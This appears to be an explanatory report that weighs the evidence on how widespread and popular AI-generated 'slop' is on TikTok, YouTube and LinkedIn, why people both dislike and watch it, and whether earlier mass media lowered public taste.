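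Many viewers had no label to identify AI content. On TikTok, 58% of the AI content had no label or other disclosure on the first date, and 41% had none on the second. Only 17% of videos that mixed AI with ordinary footage carried a label, compared with 53% of videos made entirely with AI.

Labelled and unlabelled AI videos didn't differ significantly in engagement, but the TikTok results contained only about 140 different AI videos, far too few to detect a fall as small as the roughly 7% Carney and colleagues found across more than a million posts. People shared AI videos about 15% more often than other videos, whether or not the AI videos were labelled. That comparison covers only videos that had reached the top 30, so it leaves out the many that nobody watched.

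Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, tried to measure what a feed shows a new user. For its *AI Slop Report*, it opened a new YouTube account in October 2025 and went through the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short videos. It classed 104 of them (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video. Brainrot is often, but not always, AI-generated, so the 33% doesn't measure AI slop. Kapwing repeated the exercise on TikTok in May 2026, and *The TikTok AI Slop Report* classed 294 of 500 videos (59%) as slop.

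Kapwing defines slop as "careless, low-quality content" made to farm views or sway political opinion. But its TikTok count included any video with obvious AI visuals, as well as cheaply made compilations with AI scripts and voices. It would therefore have included a carefully made AI film and missed a careless one that looked real.

Each figure also comes from a single account. A researcher who pauses to inspect a suspicious video may get more like it, and Kapwing doesn't say in its description of the method how long each video played. The company concludes that TikTok serves nearly three times as much slop as YouTube, but the two tests were seven months apart, and AI video may have become much more common in between.

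Kapwing also checked 10,742 videos on the pages for popular TikTok hashtags:

| Category | Share classed as slop |
|---|---|
| Kids | 57.4% |
| Science and education | 35.0% |
| Health | 33.8% |
| History | 33.5% |
| Fitness | 1.6% |
| Music | 1.5% |
| Fashion | 1.3% |

AI was rare in categories where viewers probably want to see a real person's body, clothes or playing. It was most common in videos for children, who have trouble judging quality and often don't choose what they watch.

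These counts don't show whether the platforms favour AI content, because nobody knows what share of uploads it makes up. If 80% of new TikTok videos were AI-generated, a feed with 59% would contain less AI content than expected, but if only 30% were, it would contain more. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, so the high share may just reflect how many AI videos there are.

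### A small advantage on LinkedIn

*AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) compares the engagement that AI content and similar human content get on LinkedIn. The study covers 995,629 public posts by 420,288 authors, dated June 2025 to February 2026. Each post had at least 50 words, the minimum the AI detector needs. The detector, EditLens, estimates how heavily AI has edited or written a text, and the team converted its output into a score from 0 (human-written) to 1 (AI-generated).

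Some authors get more engagement than others whatever they post, so the main analysis compares each post with others by the same person. This was possible for 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log(1+y_{it}) = \beta\,(\text{AI}_{it}-\overline{\text{AI}}_i) + \delta\,\overline{\text{AI}}_i + \alpha_i + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the number of reactions and comments on post *t* by author *i*, AI is the post's score, and $\overline{\text{AI}}_i$ is the author's average score. α accounts for the author's usual level of engagement, and the controls are follower numbers, month and weekday. β comes from comparing posts by the same author, and δ from comparing authors who use more AI with those who use less.

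The team estimated β at 0.152, so a post scoring 0.1 higher got about 1.5% more engagement. The median post had 76 reactions and comments, so 1.5% is roughly one more. The middle half of all posts scored between 0.41 and 0.59. A post at the top of that range is predicted to get about 3% more engagement than one at the bottom, or roughly two more reactions or comments.

Heavier users of AI did slightly worse overall than lighter users (δ = −0.137). An author whose average score was 0.1 higher got about 3.5% fewer reactions per post but 13% more comments. Heavier and lighter users also differ in other ways, such as what they write about and where they live, so comparing posts by the same author is more informative.

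Wu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis, the method that Raj and colleagues applied to authenticity, to see which features of the posts could explain the advantage. They examined ten features, grouped here into five rows:

| Feature | Posts with a higher AI score | How the feature relates to engagement | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.0% longer per 0.1 | 24% more if a post is twice as long | 59.9% |
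| Links | 11.9% less likely to have one per 0.1 | 17% less if a post has a link | 34.0% |
| Requests to comment, share or follow, and closing questions | More requests, fewer closing questions | More with requests, less with a closing question | 4.8% |
| Bullets, emoji and hashtags | Slightly more bullets and emoji, fewer hashtags | Slightly less with each | −3.2% |
| Positive tone | Slightly less positive | More if a post is positive | −3.1% |

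For example, doubling a post's length was associated with 24% more engagement, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.31, since $2^{0.31}$ is about 1.24. A post that is 3% longer should therefore get $1.03^{0.31}$, or about 1.009, times as much engagement. This 0.9% gain is about three-fifths of the total 1.5%.

Together, the ten features account for 92.4% of the engagement advantage. Among posts by the same author with similar features, a higher AI score made no detectable difference to overall engagement, though it was associated with slightly more comments. AI posts seem to have done better because they were longer and had fewer links, with little sign that the AI prose itself attracted readers.

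Even the effect of links may have little to do with what readers prefer. If LinkedIn's ranking shows posts with links to other sites to fewer people, posts without links will get more reactions because more people see them. The study counted reactions and comments but not how many people saw each post, so it can't separate wider exposure from greater interest.

### Did AI cause the extra engagement?

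The researchers didn't assign anyone to use AI, so something other than AI may have produced the advantage. Someone might write a quick remark themselves but use AI to polish the announcement of a new job. The announcement would probably be longer and get more congratulations even without AI.

The team also followed 44,936 authors over time, comparing the first and second halves of each person's posting history:

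| Change in average AI score | Authors | Engagement per post | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose by at least 0.1 | 6,616 | +5.6% | +10.7% |
| Changed by less than 0.02 | 9,460 | +1.9% | −5.7% |
| Fell by at least 0.1 | 6,314 | −6.4% | +4.5% |

AI could produce this pattern by increasing engagement, but the pattern could also arise if people who start looking for clients take up AI, post more often and spend more time replying to others in the same month. Researchers could separate these causes by randomly giving some authors an AI writing assistant and comparing their engagement with everyone else's.

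The detector's errors add further uncertainty. The team tested it on 109,355 posts published before ChatGPT existed. It placed 6.6% of them in its "AI-generated" class and only 42% in its "human-written" class, with the rest in between. In the recent posts, 23.2% were in the "AI-generated" class. If false alarms are as common now as in the older posts, the true share is at least

$$\frac{0.232-0.066}{1-0.066} \approx 0.18$$

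or about 18%. It could be much higher, because the detector may also miss AI text. Wu and colleagues cite another estimate that more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts are AI-generated.

Random errors in the scores would make the link between AI and engagement look weaker than it is, but systematic errors could make a link appear where none exists. The results by country suggest systematic error. Authors in Brazil had the highest average score, 0.589, but those who posted in English averaged only 0.483 on their English posts, close to the American average of 0.492. The detector may therefore give higher scores to Portuguese. If it also gives higher scores to polished human writing, some of the extra engagement that appears to come from AI is really due to polish. The team could check this by running the same analysis on the posts from before ChatGPT, where any link between scores and engagement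 couldn't come from AI.

Engagement wouldn't measure quality even with a perfect AI detector. One post in the study promised readers an easy way to make money and told them to comment "TRUST" to receive it. Posts that asked for comments got about 60% more of them than the same author's other posts, but someone who types "TRUST" to get a document hasn't expressed an opinion of the post. Complaints also count as comments, and Kapwing quotes BBC journalist Joe Tidy's observation that comments attacking AI videos often get far more likes than the videos.

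### What did viewers of AI hits come back for?

Kapwing also looked for AI slop among the 100 top trending YouTube channels in each country and collected their view counts from the tracking site Social Blade. By October 2025, the most-viewed slop channel was Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations, with 2.07 billion views. South Korea's Three Minutes Wisdom, in which cute pets typically defeat wild animals, had 2.02 billion.

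Bandar Apna Dost averaged about 4 million views across more than 500 videos. Three Minutes Wisdom averaged 14 million across 140 videos, similar to the average for an episode of *Fruit Love Island*.

People could follow the contestants on *Fruit Love Island* and vote on the plot, which gave them reasons to return that any serial might offer. The two YouTube channels came closer to repeating the same joke. Many of the monkey videos are variations on the same set-ups, so a viewer can start anywhere and know what is coming. Processing fluency might explain some of the appeal, because a familiar character in a familiar situation takes almost no effort to follow.

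But view counts don't measure how many people returned. An average of 4 million views per video could come from the same 4 million people watching every video or from a different 4 million each time. The feed's recommendations also affect who returns.

Subscriptions are better evidence, since people choose to subscribe. The most-subscribed AI slop channel, with 5.95 million subscribers, was Cuentos Facinantes, which makes videos based on the *Dragon Ball* cartoons. But some subscribers may be fake. Stanusch and colleagues note that some of YouTube's leading AI channels in May 2025 showed signs of artificially inflated growth and views.

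Estimates of these channels' earnings are even less reliable. Kapwing and PhilSTAR Life both cited Social Blade, but Kapwing estimated that Bandar Apna Dost could make $4.25 million a year, while PhilSTAR Life put the figure at more than $33.6 million. Both estimates assume that the channel earns advertising money from its views, which neither source established.

Pakistan had 20 AI slop channels among its top 100, compared with nine in the United States and eight in Spain. That is a lot for a new kind of content, but other channels held most of the places in all three countries. We can't say whether AI channels were more likely to succeed than human-made ones without knowing how many AI channels failed.

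### Feeds with nothing but AI video

In a mixed feed, people may watch AI videos because they come up next. People who open an app that shows only AI video are more clearly choosing to watch it. OpenAI and Meta both launched such feeds in late September 2025. OpenAI's Sora app let people generate short videos and scroll through other people's, and Meta added a similar feed called Vibes to its Meta AI app.

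Sora reached a million downloads in five days, faster than ChatGPT, although people needed an invitation and an iPhone. Broderick and Bumas report in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since* that iPhone downloads then fell from nearly 2.7 million by the end of October to 1.9 million in November and 1.5 million in December. An Android version kept the monthly total above 3 million for a while, but the total had fallen to about 1.1 million by February 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

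People also seem to have lost interest in Sora clips on other platforms as the novelty wore off. Some accounts that reposted the clips got millions of views, but their most successful posts all came within a week or two of the launch. In the first half of December, only 20 YouTube videos with a Sora hashtag reached a million views, though that count leaves out clips whose posters didn't mention Sora.

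Figures for regular use are harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, Sora grew to about a million users, then fell to around 500,000 and never recovered. RCTV cites much bleaker figures from the data company Sensor Tower, passed on by an investor, in which only 2% of people were still using the app seven days after installing it, and 1% after 30 days.

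The 1% retention figure is probably misleading by itself. Sora had about 9.2 million downloads by the end of December, and 1% of that is only 92,000. Yet Sora averaged 4.7 million monthly users in March, according to Sensor Tower data in Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). Retention figures usually count only people who open an app on one particular day, so they miss occasional users. Both figures could be right if many people opened Sora now and then but few made it a habit.

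OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave 26 April as the last day for the app and website. Weak demand was one of several reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power that OpenAI wanted for other products. The Wall Street Journal put the cost at about a million dollars a day, and also reported copyright problems and worries among OpenAI staff that low-quality videos could damage the company's brand.

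Vibes started small for a company of Meta's size. Tubefilter (2025) reported that daily users of the Meta AI app rose from 775,000 to 2.7 million in the four weeks around the feed's launch. According to internal documents obtained by Business Insider, Vibes itself had about 2 million daily users in early November. Molla, of Sherwood News, points out that this was roughly three times Sora's 673,000, but tiny compared with the 150 million of Threads, which Meta also promotes through Facebook and Instagram.

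Reports on Meta's internal documents differ on whether usage of Vibes, its AI feed, was growing. Social Media Today described a slight weekly decline, while Briefly's *Internal documents show how many people are using Meta's Vibes AI feed* gave growth of about 1%, so usage was probably almost flat. Vibes had 702,000 daily users in India but only 23,000 in Europe, where it had launched days earlier.

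About 30 million people used the Meta AI app in October, but only 2.7 million, or about 9% of that number, used it on a given day in the middle of the month. According to Social Media Today, social media apps typically have about half as many daily users as monthly ones. This suggests that most people who tried the Meta AI app didn't come back often, although some may have used it for its chatbot rather than for videos.

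Meta evidently saw enough promise in Vibes to continue with it. The company was testing a separate Vibes app by February 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). An undated Meta help page refers to a Vibes app and website that were not yet available everywhere. More recent usage figures would show whether Vibes has found a lasting audience.

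These results are compatible with AI videos doing well on TikTok and YouTube. A mixed feed can select the few popular AI videos and place them among human-made ones, so viewers get variety and may not notice which are which. An all-AI feed has to fill every slot with AI videos, and its novelty soon fades. Viewers may tolerate AI videos that turn up in a feed without seeking them out.

Sora and Vibes also had a disadvantage unrelated to AI, because most new apps struggle to draw people away from TikTok. The fairest comparison would be with a new app for human-made short videos launched with the same publicity. Some people also used Sora mainly to make videos, and demand for video generators continued elsewhere. Even before OpenAI announced the closure, the Chinese video generator Kling had more monthly users than Sora, averaging 7.8 million in March.

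### Have platforms' rules made a difference?

Platforms have responded to complaints about slop mostly by adjusting payments and giving users more control. YouTube doesn't let creators earn money from repetitious or "inauthentic" content, and on 15 July 2025 it updated its guidelines to better identify mass-produced videos. It still allows AI-generated content and requires creators to disclose it. Later that year, TikTok announced a control that lets people see more or less AI content. LinkedIn has a button for reporting slop.

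None of the studies described here measures whether these steps worked. Kapwing found AI slop channels with billions of views three months after YouTube's update, but most of those views may date from before it. The update concerned payment, so a video could stop earning money and still be watched. The update might still reduce slop over time, since producers who can't earn from YouTube have less reason to post there.

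Kapwing's 59% likewise doesn't show that TikTok's control failed, because Kapwing tested what a new account receives, and the control affects only users who find and change it. The LinkedIn data end in February 2026, several months before reports of the reporting button appeared.

TikTok could test its AI-content control by offering a random group of new users a prominent choice between more and less AI content when they sign up. Their choices would show what they say they want. TikTok could then compare their time on the app and their satisfaction with those of users who weren't offered the choice. If people who chose less spent as much time on the app and liked it more, TikTok would have little reason to keep showing them so much AI content.

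## Why do some people enjoy slop while most say they dislike it?

In surveys, Americans who object to AI-generated content usually outnumber those who welcome it, but many don't mind either way. So the gap between what people say and what gets views may exist partly because some people complain while others watch. Some people do both, and their reasons may be quite different.

### What people tell surveys

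Gartner's *49% of U.S. Consumers Say GenAI Has Made Content Quality Worse* (2026) reports that 49% of 307 people surveyed in March 2026 agreed that generative AI had made the quality of available content worse, as did 57% of the Gen Z and millennial respondents. With such a small sample, the margin of error on the 49% is nearly 6 percentage points. Gartner sells advice to marketing executives and presented the result at its own marketing conference. A single survey also can't show whether opinion is changing.

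The entertainment data company Luminate has surveyed Americans about generative AI quarterly since May 2025. It asks people aged 13 and over who have heard of the technology whether they would be more or less interested in music if they knew AI had helped produce it. Net interest, the share who say "more" minus the share who say "less", fell from −13% in May 2025 (1,697 people) to −20% in November and December (1,752 people), according to *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026).

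Net interest seems to have recovered somewhat since the fall. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) shows that it had already reached −20% in September, with 44% less interested and 24% more interested. Interspace Music's *Luminate Study* gives later figures, apparently from a report that Luminate published in July 2026. In these, 38% were less interested and 28% more interested, a net of −10%. With about 1,700 people in each wave, chance alone would rarely move the net figure by more than about 5 points, so both the fall and the recovery are probably real.

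Luminate didn't ask people why they changed their minds. In Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, Schomer suggests that campaigns by musicians, worries about jobs, and fatigue with AI may have contributed to the fall.

Schomer also reported that interest had fallen most among the youngest listeners, from −6% to −16%. But this group had fewer than 500 people in each wave, and a change of 10 points is about the most that chance would usually produce. The group also combined teenagers with people in their twenties, whose views may differ sharply. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*, the July report found that people aged 13 to 17 were more likely to be attracted than put off by AI in every type of media. Their net interest in AI-generated social media content was 58 points higher than that of people aged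 18 to 24.

People who object are often the largest group but not a majority. When Luminate asked 1,420 music listeners about new songs composed by AI, 46% were uncomfortable with them, 30% were indifferent and 24% were comfortable. Enjoyment may be rarer on social media. *Half of US adults who use social media want better labels* reports a survey by the technology site CNET in which only 11% of 2,443 American social media users considered AI posts useful or entertaining, and 21% wanted a total ban on AI-generated content.

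Most of these questions are about AI content in general, so they measure people's reaction to an AI label more than to poor work. One exception is a question from DoubleVerify, a company that measures the quality of advertising placements and so benefits if advertisers worry about slop. AdNews' *Australian consumers dislike brands next to AI slop* (2026) reports that 42% of the company's Asia-Pacific respondents would think worse of a brand after seeing its advertisements beside low-quality AI content, while 29% would think better of it. Some of that 29% may have liked the content or overlooked the words "low-quality".

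### What Reddit users enjoy and complain about

Surveys with fixed answers give little idea of what people like or dislike about slop, so Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop". The posts and comments dated from January 2023 to October 2025 and came from six forums, including r/aifails, r/FacebookAIslop and r/youtube. Li and Banks grouped the ideas into four themes, and the counts overlap because one comment could express several ideas.

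| Theme | Posts and comments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Distorted bodies, cruelty, senseless plots, false claims |
| Platforms that push slop | 110 | Repetitive feeds, controls that don't work, suspicious likes |
| Resistance | 103 | Blaming creators, reporting videos, cancelling subscriptions |
| Entertainment | 80 | Enjoyment (68), nostalgia for the older internet (12) |

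Many complaints were about what the videos showed. Posters mentioned visual faults 108 times and immoral content, such as kittens in a blender and black cats who were always the villains, 92 times. Only 35 posts or comments objected to the content's origin, for example because it lacked human creativity. One poster liked an image's message of acceptance for transgender children but wanted a human artist to redraw it.

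People enjoyed slop for different reasons. Some found AI-generated cats cute, and one wrote, "This is the AI slop that I want." Others enjoyed absurdity, such as Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank, or said that a video had taught them something. One person's favourite kind of slop showed people falling from a cliffside thrill ride. Some denied that the videos they liked were slop.

Enjoyment appeared in about 13% of the posts and comments, but the share of the public that enjoys slop could be higher or lower. People join forums such as r/aifails to share bad examples, and people who happily watch AI cat videos have little reason to go there. The search also required the phrase "AI slop", which is an insult, so it missed people who called a video funny without using that phrase. But these forums may also attract people who love laughing at AI mistakes, so they could overstate ironic enjoyment.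 One researcher did the initial coding and the other reviewed it, which is reasonable for identifying kinds of reactions but makes the exact counts less reliable.

### "Slop" as a social judgement

People may also call something slop to show others where they stand. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) analysed 25 million comments on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News. The share of accusations of AI-generated text that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold between 2023 and 2026. "Slop" made up 94% of these labels. Older words for fake comments, such as "shill", did not become similarly more common, so the rise wasn't part of a general increase in suspicion.

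The researchers then compared human-written comments that were accused of being AI-generated with similar comments that weren't. Features that distinguish AI writing from human writing didn't predict which human comments people accused. Miklian and Katsos conclude that the accusation mainly serves to police who counts as authentic and to signal group membership, and that it isn't an effective way to detect AI.

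Book reviewers sometimes use the accusation in a similar way. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examined 36 reviews that suspected AI authorship, seven of which offered no evidence. Two of the accused books couldn't contain any text by a language model, and their reviewers seem to have meant that the writing was generic. It is harder to dismiss the suspicion about a few other books, because several reviewers independently raised it for each one. People may be better at spotting AI in a video of a cat with human fingers than in a paragraph of prose.

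If people use "slop" partly to mean what their own group rejects, hardly anyone will say they like it. A viewer who enjoys an AI video can call it something else, as some of the posters Li and Banks studied did. In surveys, people will therefore report less enjoyment when asked whether they like slop than when shown a video and asked how much they enjoyed it.

### A defence of slop and a reply

Kommers and colleagues argue that slop spreads because it meets demand that human makers can't. There is already more content than anyone could watch, but each person would also enjoy things that nobody has made because the audience is too small. Suppose 40 people would each get a dollar's worth of pleasure from a film of their village football team performing *Julius Caesar*. The film isn't worth making if it costs $500, but if AI can produce it for 50 cents, it is worth making for even one of them.

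Kommers and colleagues give the example of a child who would love a video of their father dancing wildly in his underwear. The father won't do it, but AI can make the video. People can also use such content to express themselves, for instance by making a realistic picture of themselves walking on the moon. Kommers and colleagues don't claim every use is good, and their examples of slop serving someone's purpose include a dictator's propaganda.

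They add that cheap, popular forms have often gained respect later, as kitsch did. IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026) makes the same point about tabloids, memes and reality TV. *In defense of slop* offers a more modest defence, treating slop as a by-product of cheaper creation without praising it. It argues that people take fewer risks and make fewer bad things when each attempt is expensive.

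In *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026) reply that the dancing father is a poor example. Kommers and colleagues define slop partly by its mass production and lack of anything to communicate, but the child is making a private joke about someone they know. They add that pleasing one child is not a social function. However, Kommers and colleagues allow slop to be personalised, as long as the same process could produce it in bulk.

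More importantly, the demand argument doesn't explain the most successful slop. A video of rabbits on a trampoline appeals to millions of people, not to a tiny audience that was once too expensive to serve. Lower production costs may explain why someone could make so many videos like it, but people were already making funny animal videos.

Nishal and colleagues also question whether the demand is authentic. Platforms design their apps to keep people consuming, so they may have partly created the desire for endless content. If so, satisfying that desire isn't necessarily a benefit. This fits the earlier model of a viewer who keeps watching on impulse after losing interest, but neither paper measures how much of the demand for slop is of this kind. Nishal and colleagues propose interviews and surveys to find out.

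Nishal and colleagues also argue that slop harms people other than its makers. Generating it uses energy, and it strengthens the companies that own the platforms. Large amounts of it could manipulate public opinion even if no single item does. The father in the underwear video never agreed to appear in it. Slop may also damage online communities where people learn from each other's creative work, by crowding out what they make. This last harm could outlast any particular video, but Nishal and colleagues cite other work to support it and don't estimate its size. The evidence on crowding out among books is mixed.

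Even if critics were wrong about kitsch, that doesn't show they are wrong about slop. The same reasoning would also defend spam and clickbait. Nishal and colleagues think critics could reappraise kitsch because people had shared it, discussed it over many years and judged it by recognisable artistic standards. Fan fiction has similar advantages, because its writers share conventions and give each other feedback. Nishal and colleagues argue that personalised slop gives people little to discuss together.

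But here they rely on the dancing father, an example they had rejected as untypical of slop. Mass-market slop can be a shared experience, and the fan accounts and plot votes around *Fruit Love Island* are much closer to fan fiction than to a private joke. They don't show whether anyone will still care about the series in ten years.

### How people can dislike slop and still watch it

A minority of fans could produce very high view counts even if people who dislike slop never watched it. For example, if 11% of an app's 100 million users enjoy AI videos and each of them watches five a day, they generate 55 million views a day. None of the surveys described here linked people's answers to their viewing records, which researchers would need to do to find out how often the same person both objects to slop and watches it.

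For people who really do both, there are at least four explanations.

Some people may enjoy slop because they don't recognise it as AI work. In the CNET survey reported in O'Rourke's *Can You Identify AI Content?* (2026), only 44% of people were confident that they could tell real content from AI content, and 25% did nothing to check. In Verasight's *Eight-in-ten Americans see AI on social media at least sometimes* (2026), 16% said they never or almost never saw AI there, and some of them had probably seen it without noticing. Rafferty's *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll on political advertising. Voters who never found out or suspected that they had been fooled couldn't report it. Blind tests give more direct evidence, since many people hostile to AI art chose an AI-made favourite that they thought was human work. But failing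 to recognise AI work can't explain why people watch videos that they themselves call AI slop.

People may also dislike AI content in general but like a particular item. A survey question about "AI music" probably brings typical or notorious examples to mind, while someone scrolling a feed reacts to one funny cat video. Sprout Social's *Q1 2026 Pulse Survey Analysis* (2026), from a company that sells social media software, found that 30% of people named entertainment as the main reason they stop scrolling, compared with 17% who named the creator's personality. Similarly, someone can find a chatbot handy and still think that AI is bad for society. *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Pew poll which found that Americans had a largely negative view of AI while using it more than ever.

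Ironic viewing is the explanation with the weakest evidence. One poster in Li and Banks' study claimed to have "ironically never skipped" an AI slop video, and there are forums for sharing AI failures. But people may also say they watch ironically because they are embarrassed to enjoy it. Fixing the mistakes in a video could help distinguish the two groups, since people who watch to mock it should lose interest, while those who secretly like the story should enjoy it at least as much.

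Finally, people may tolerate what their feeds show them. About a third of Luminate's respondents were neither more nor less interested in AI music. Gartner found that 59% of consumers prefer to do several media or technology activities at once, and someone who is texting during a video may not care much which video it is. Kommers and colleagues also note that content needn't be very rewarding when it takes almost no effort to find. Some people tolerate slop reluctantly. Some of Li and Banks' posters had clicked "not interested" hundreds of times or erased a decade of viewing history, and slop still appeared in their feeds. Leaving the platform would have meant giving up everything else on it.

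An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by randomly changing one thing at a time for people who say they dislike AI content:

| Why the person watches | Add a prominent AI label | Repair the visible mistakes | Offer a good human-made video that is just as easy to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recognise AI | Watches much less | Little change | Chooses whichever they like more |
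| Likes this item | Little change | Same or more viewing | Often stays with the AI video |
| Watches ironically | Same or more viewing | Watches less | Often stays with the AI video |
| Tolerates it | Little change | Little change | Switches readily |

In the label test, a small fall in viewing, like the fall in likes on TikTok, wouldn't show that most viewers had been fooled. The researchers would also need to ask viewers afterwards whether they had noticed the label and what they had thought before seeing it.

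A person's reason for watching can also change. Someone might start watching *Fruit Love Island* to laugh at the mismatched arms, then come back the next day to find out which contestant gets voted off.

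## Have earlier mass media lowered public taste?

For most of a century, critics have accused films, radio and television of lowering public taste, but the best studies of these media measured test scores and votes, not taste. The results are mixed. More entertainment television seems to have held back some Italian children, while early American television did not detectably harm preschoolers.

### The case against mass culture

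In *Avant-Garde and Kitsch*, Greenberg (1939) asked how one society could produce both a poem by T. S. Eliot and a Tin Pan Alley song. His answer was partly economic. Peasants who moved to industrial cities left their folk culture behind and learned to read, but had little leisure to learn to enjoy difficult art. They still wanted entertainment, so businesses sold them kitsch, which borrowed the effects of serious art without its difficulty.

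Sakai (2026), in *Clement Greenberg and the Politics of the Avant-Garde in His Early Writings*, reads Greenberg's essay as part of a magazine's quarrel with Stalinist cultural policy. According to an editor's note to the essay, Greenberg later rejected much of it, including its definition of kitsch, and came to see middlebrow taste as the greater threat to high art.

Adorno and Horkheimer (1944), in *The Culture Industry*, put more of the blame on companies. They wrote that culture "now impresses the same stamp on everything", with films, radio and magazines forming one uniform system. Producers said they gave the public what it wanted. Adorno and Horkheimer replied that the industry had shaped those wants, so its popularity couldn't justify it. Adorno later explained that they had dropped the phrase "mass culture" because it suggested the masses had created this culture themselves.

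Together, these essays suggest the following argument:

1. Some works are better than others, by a standard that isn't just the preference of a privileged group.
2. Mass media mostly supply standardised work that people can enjoy without effort.
3. People who spend years with such work become less able to appreciate better work, or less inclined to choose it.
4. Mass media therefore lower public taste.

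Greenberg's history gives the third premise little support. The city workers he describes had never learned to enjoy difficult painting, so kitsch couldn't have taken that ability away from them. Adorno and Horkheimer claim that the culture industry trains its audience, but they argue from examples and don't compare people who consumed more of its products with people who consumed less.

### Three replies

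The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu attacked the first premise. In *Distinction* (1979), he used surveys from the 1960s to show that musical preferences followed class and schooling. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* appealed mainly to groups such as university teachers and artists, and *The Blue Danube* to manual workers. Bourdieu argued that people use these preferences to mark their social position. If "better" taste just means what educated people like, mass media can move the public away from one class's taste but can't lower taste in general.

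However, the survey results would be much the same if schooling taught people to hear more in Bach. The standard that trained readers shared in the prose experiment could likewise be a fashion, a skill or both. Bourdieu's evidence also suggests that people learn their tastes, and the third premise depends on this.

The American sociologist Herbert Gans, in *Popular Culture and High Culture* (1974), disputed the first and third premises. He argued that different groups have their own standards, suited to their education and circumstances, and that critics had little evidence that popular culture harmed its audience. He was right about the evidence, but a lack of good studies doesn't show there was no harm.

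Research on cultural "omnivores" challenges the third premise more directly. Richard Peterson and Roger Kern compared American surveys from 1982 and 1992 and found that devotees of classical music and opera liked a greater number of popular genres in the later survey, so popular music evidently hadn't spoiled opera for them. But these people had already learned to enjoy opera, and the critics were worried about people who never would.

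*Demand* (2011), a handbook chapter on the economics of culture, cites Italian survey data in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened mainly to popular music. Making music may broaden people's taste, but people with broad taste may also be more likely to take up an instrument.

### Berlusconi's television

Italy in the early 1980s nearly provided the comparison group needed to test the third premise. The businessman Silvio Berlusconi built the television network Mediaset by taking over local stations, so some towns could watch it years before others. For *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017) obtained details of all 1,710 transmitters Mediaset was using in 1985. These gave about half of the population a good signal, and 98% had one by the end of 1990.

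Durante and colleagues compared schedules from 1983 to 1987 and found that Mediaset channels gave 35 percentage points more of their airtime to entertainment than the public broadcaster, RAI, and 28 points less to education. Critics on two review sites rated Mediaset's films about half a point lower than RAI's on average. Mediaset had no news programmes until 1991, so its early effects can't have come from biased news.

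Towns with a good signal tended to be richer, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore calculated two signals for each town, one that allowed for the mountains in between and one that ignored them. In simplified form, their model is

$$\text{Vote}_m = \beta\,\text{Signal}_m + \gamma\,\text{SignalFree}_m + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_m$$

Here *m* is a town, Signal is the actual signal strength and SignalFree is what the strength would have been on flat land. Holding SignalFree constant leaves differences in signal strength that depend on whether a hill happened to block the signal. The controls include income, schooling, terrain and the local area.

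A Mediaset signal one standard deviation stronger in 1985 raised the vote for Berlusconi's party by 0.85 percentage points in 1994, when he first stood for office. The effect lasted for five elections. By 1994 every town had been receiving Mediaset for years, and Durante and colleagues estimate that the early towns received it only about three years before the others.

They also used a 2012 test of adult skills. Among people who were under ten in 1985, the same difference in signal lowered numeracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation and literacy by about a fifth. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals from a loss of 30 points to a loss of 1 for numeracy, and from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 2 for literacy. The researchers also had to use the signal where people lived in 2012, and some had grown up elsewhere. People who were older in 1985 showed no reliable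 loss.

None of these findings measures taste. The literacy test used everyday texts. Poor readers probably enjoy fewer difficult novels, but nobody asked the people tested what they read or watched. Voting for Berlusconi isn't a failure of taste either. In the American Economic Association's *Entertainment and the rise of populism* (2019), Durante suggests that television's simple language made viewers more receptive to politicians who spoke simply. That would be a preference for easy material over difficult, but the study didn't test whether early viewers preferred simpler speech.

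Older viewers showed the closest thing to a change in preference. Among people who were 55 or over in 1985, those with a signal one standard deviation stronger became 16.6 percentage points more likely to get their news mainly from Mediaset after it introduced news programmes, as a result of the stronger signal. Years of light entertainment had apparently given them a habit of watching the network that carried over to news. This supports the idea that a supplier can shape what its audience later wants. But the habit is loyalty to a network, which people might also develop if its programmes were excellent.

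### Other natural experiments

Evidence from the arrival of television in the United States is more reassuring. American cities got their first stations at different times, partly because the government stopped issuing licences between 1948 and 1952. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007) used the 1965 test results of about 350,000 pupils in grades 6, 9 and 12. In a city where television arrived in 1952, for example, the sixth-graders had grown up with it, but the twelfth-graders had been at least four when it came. The researchers compared the differences in scores between grades in such cities with the differences in cities that got television earlier.

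Each extra year of television before school raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, which isn't reliably different from zero. The data rule out a loss of much more than 0.03. The effect seemed to depend on what television replaced. A year of television raised scores by an estimated 0.09 standard deviations for children whose parents had probably read to them least, while the estimate was slightly negative for those whose parents had probably read to them most. Neither estimate is statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups is.

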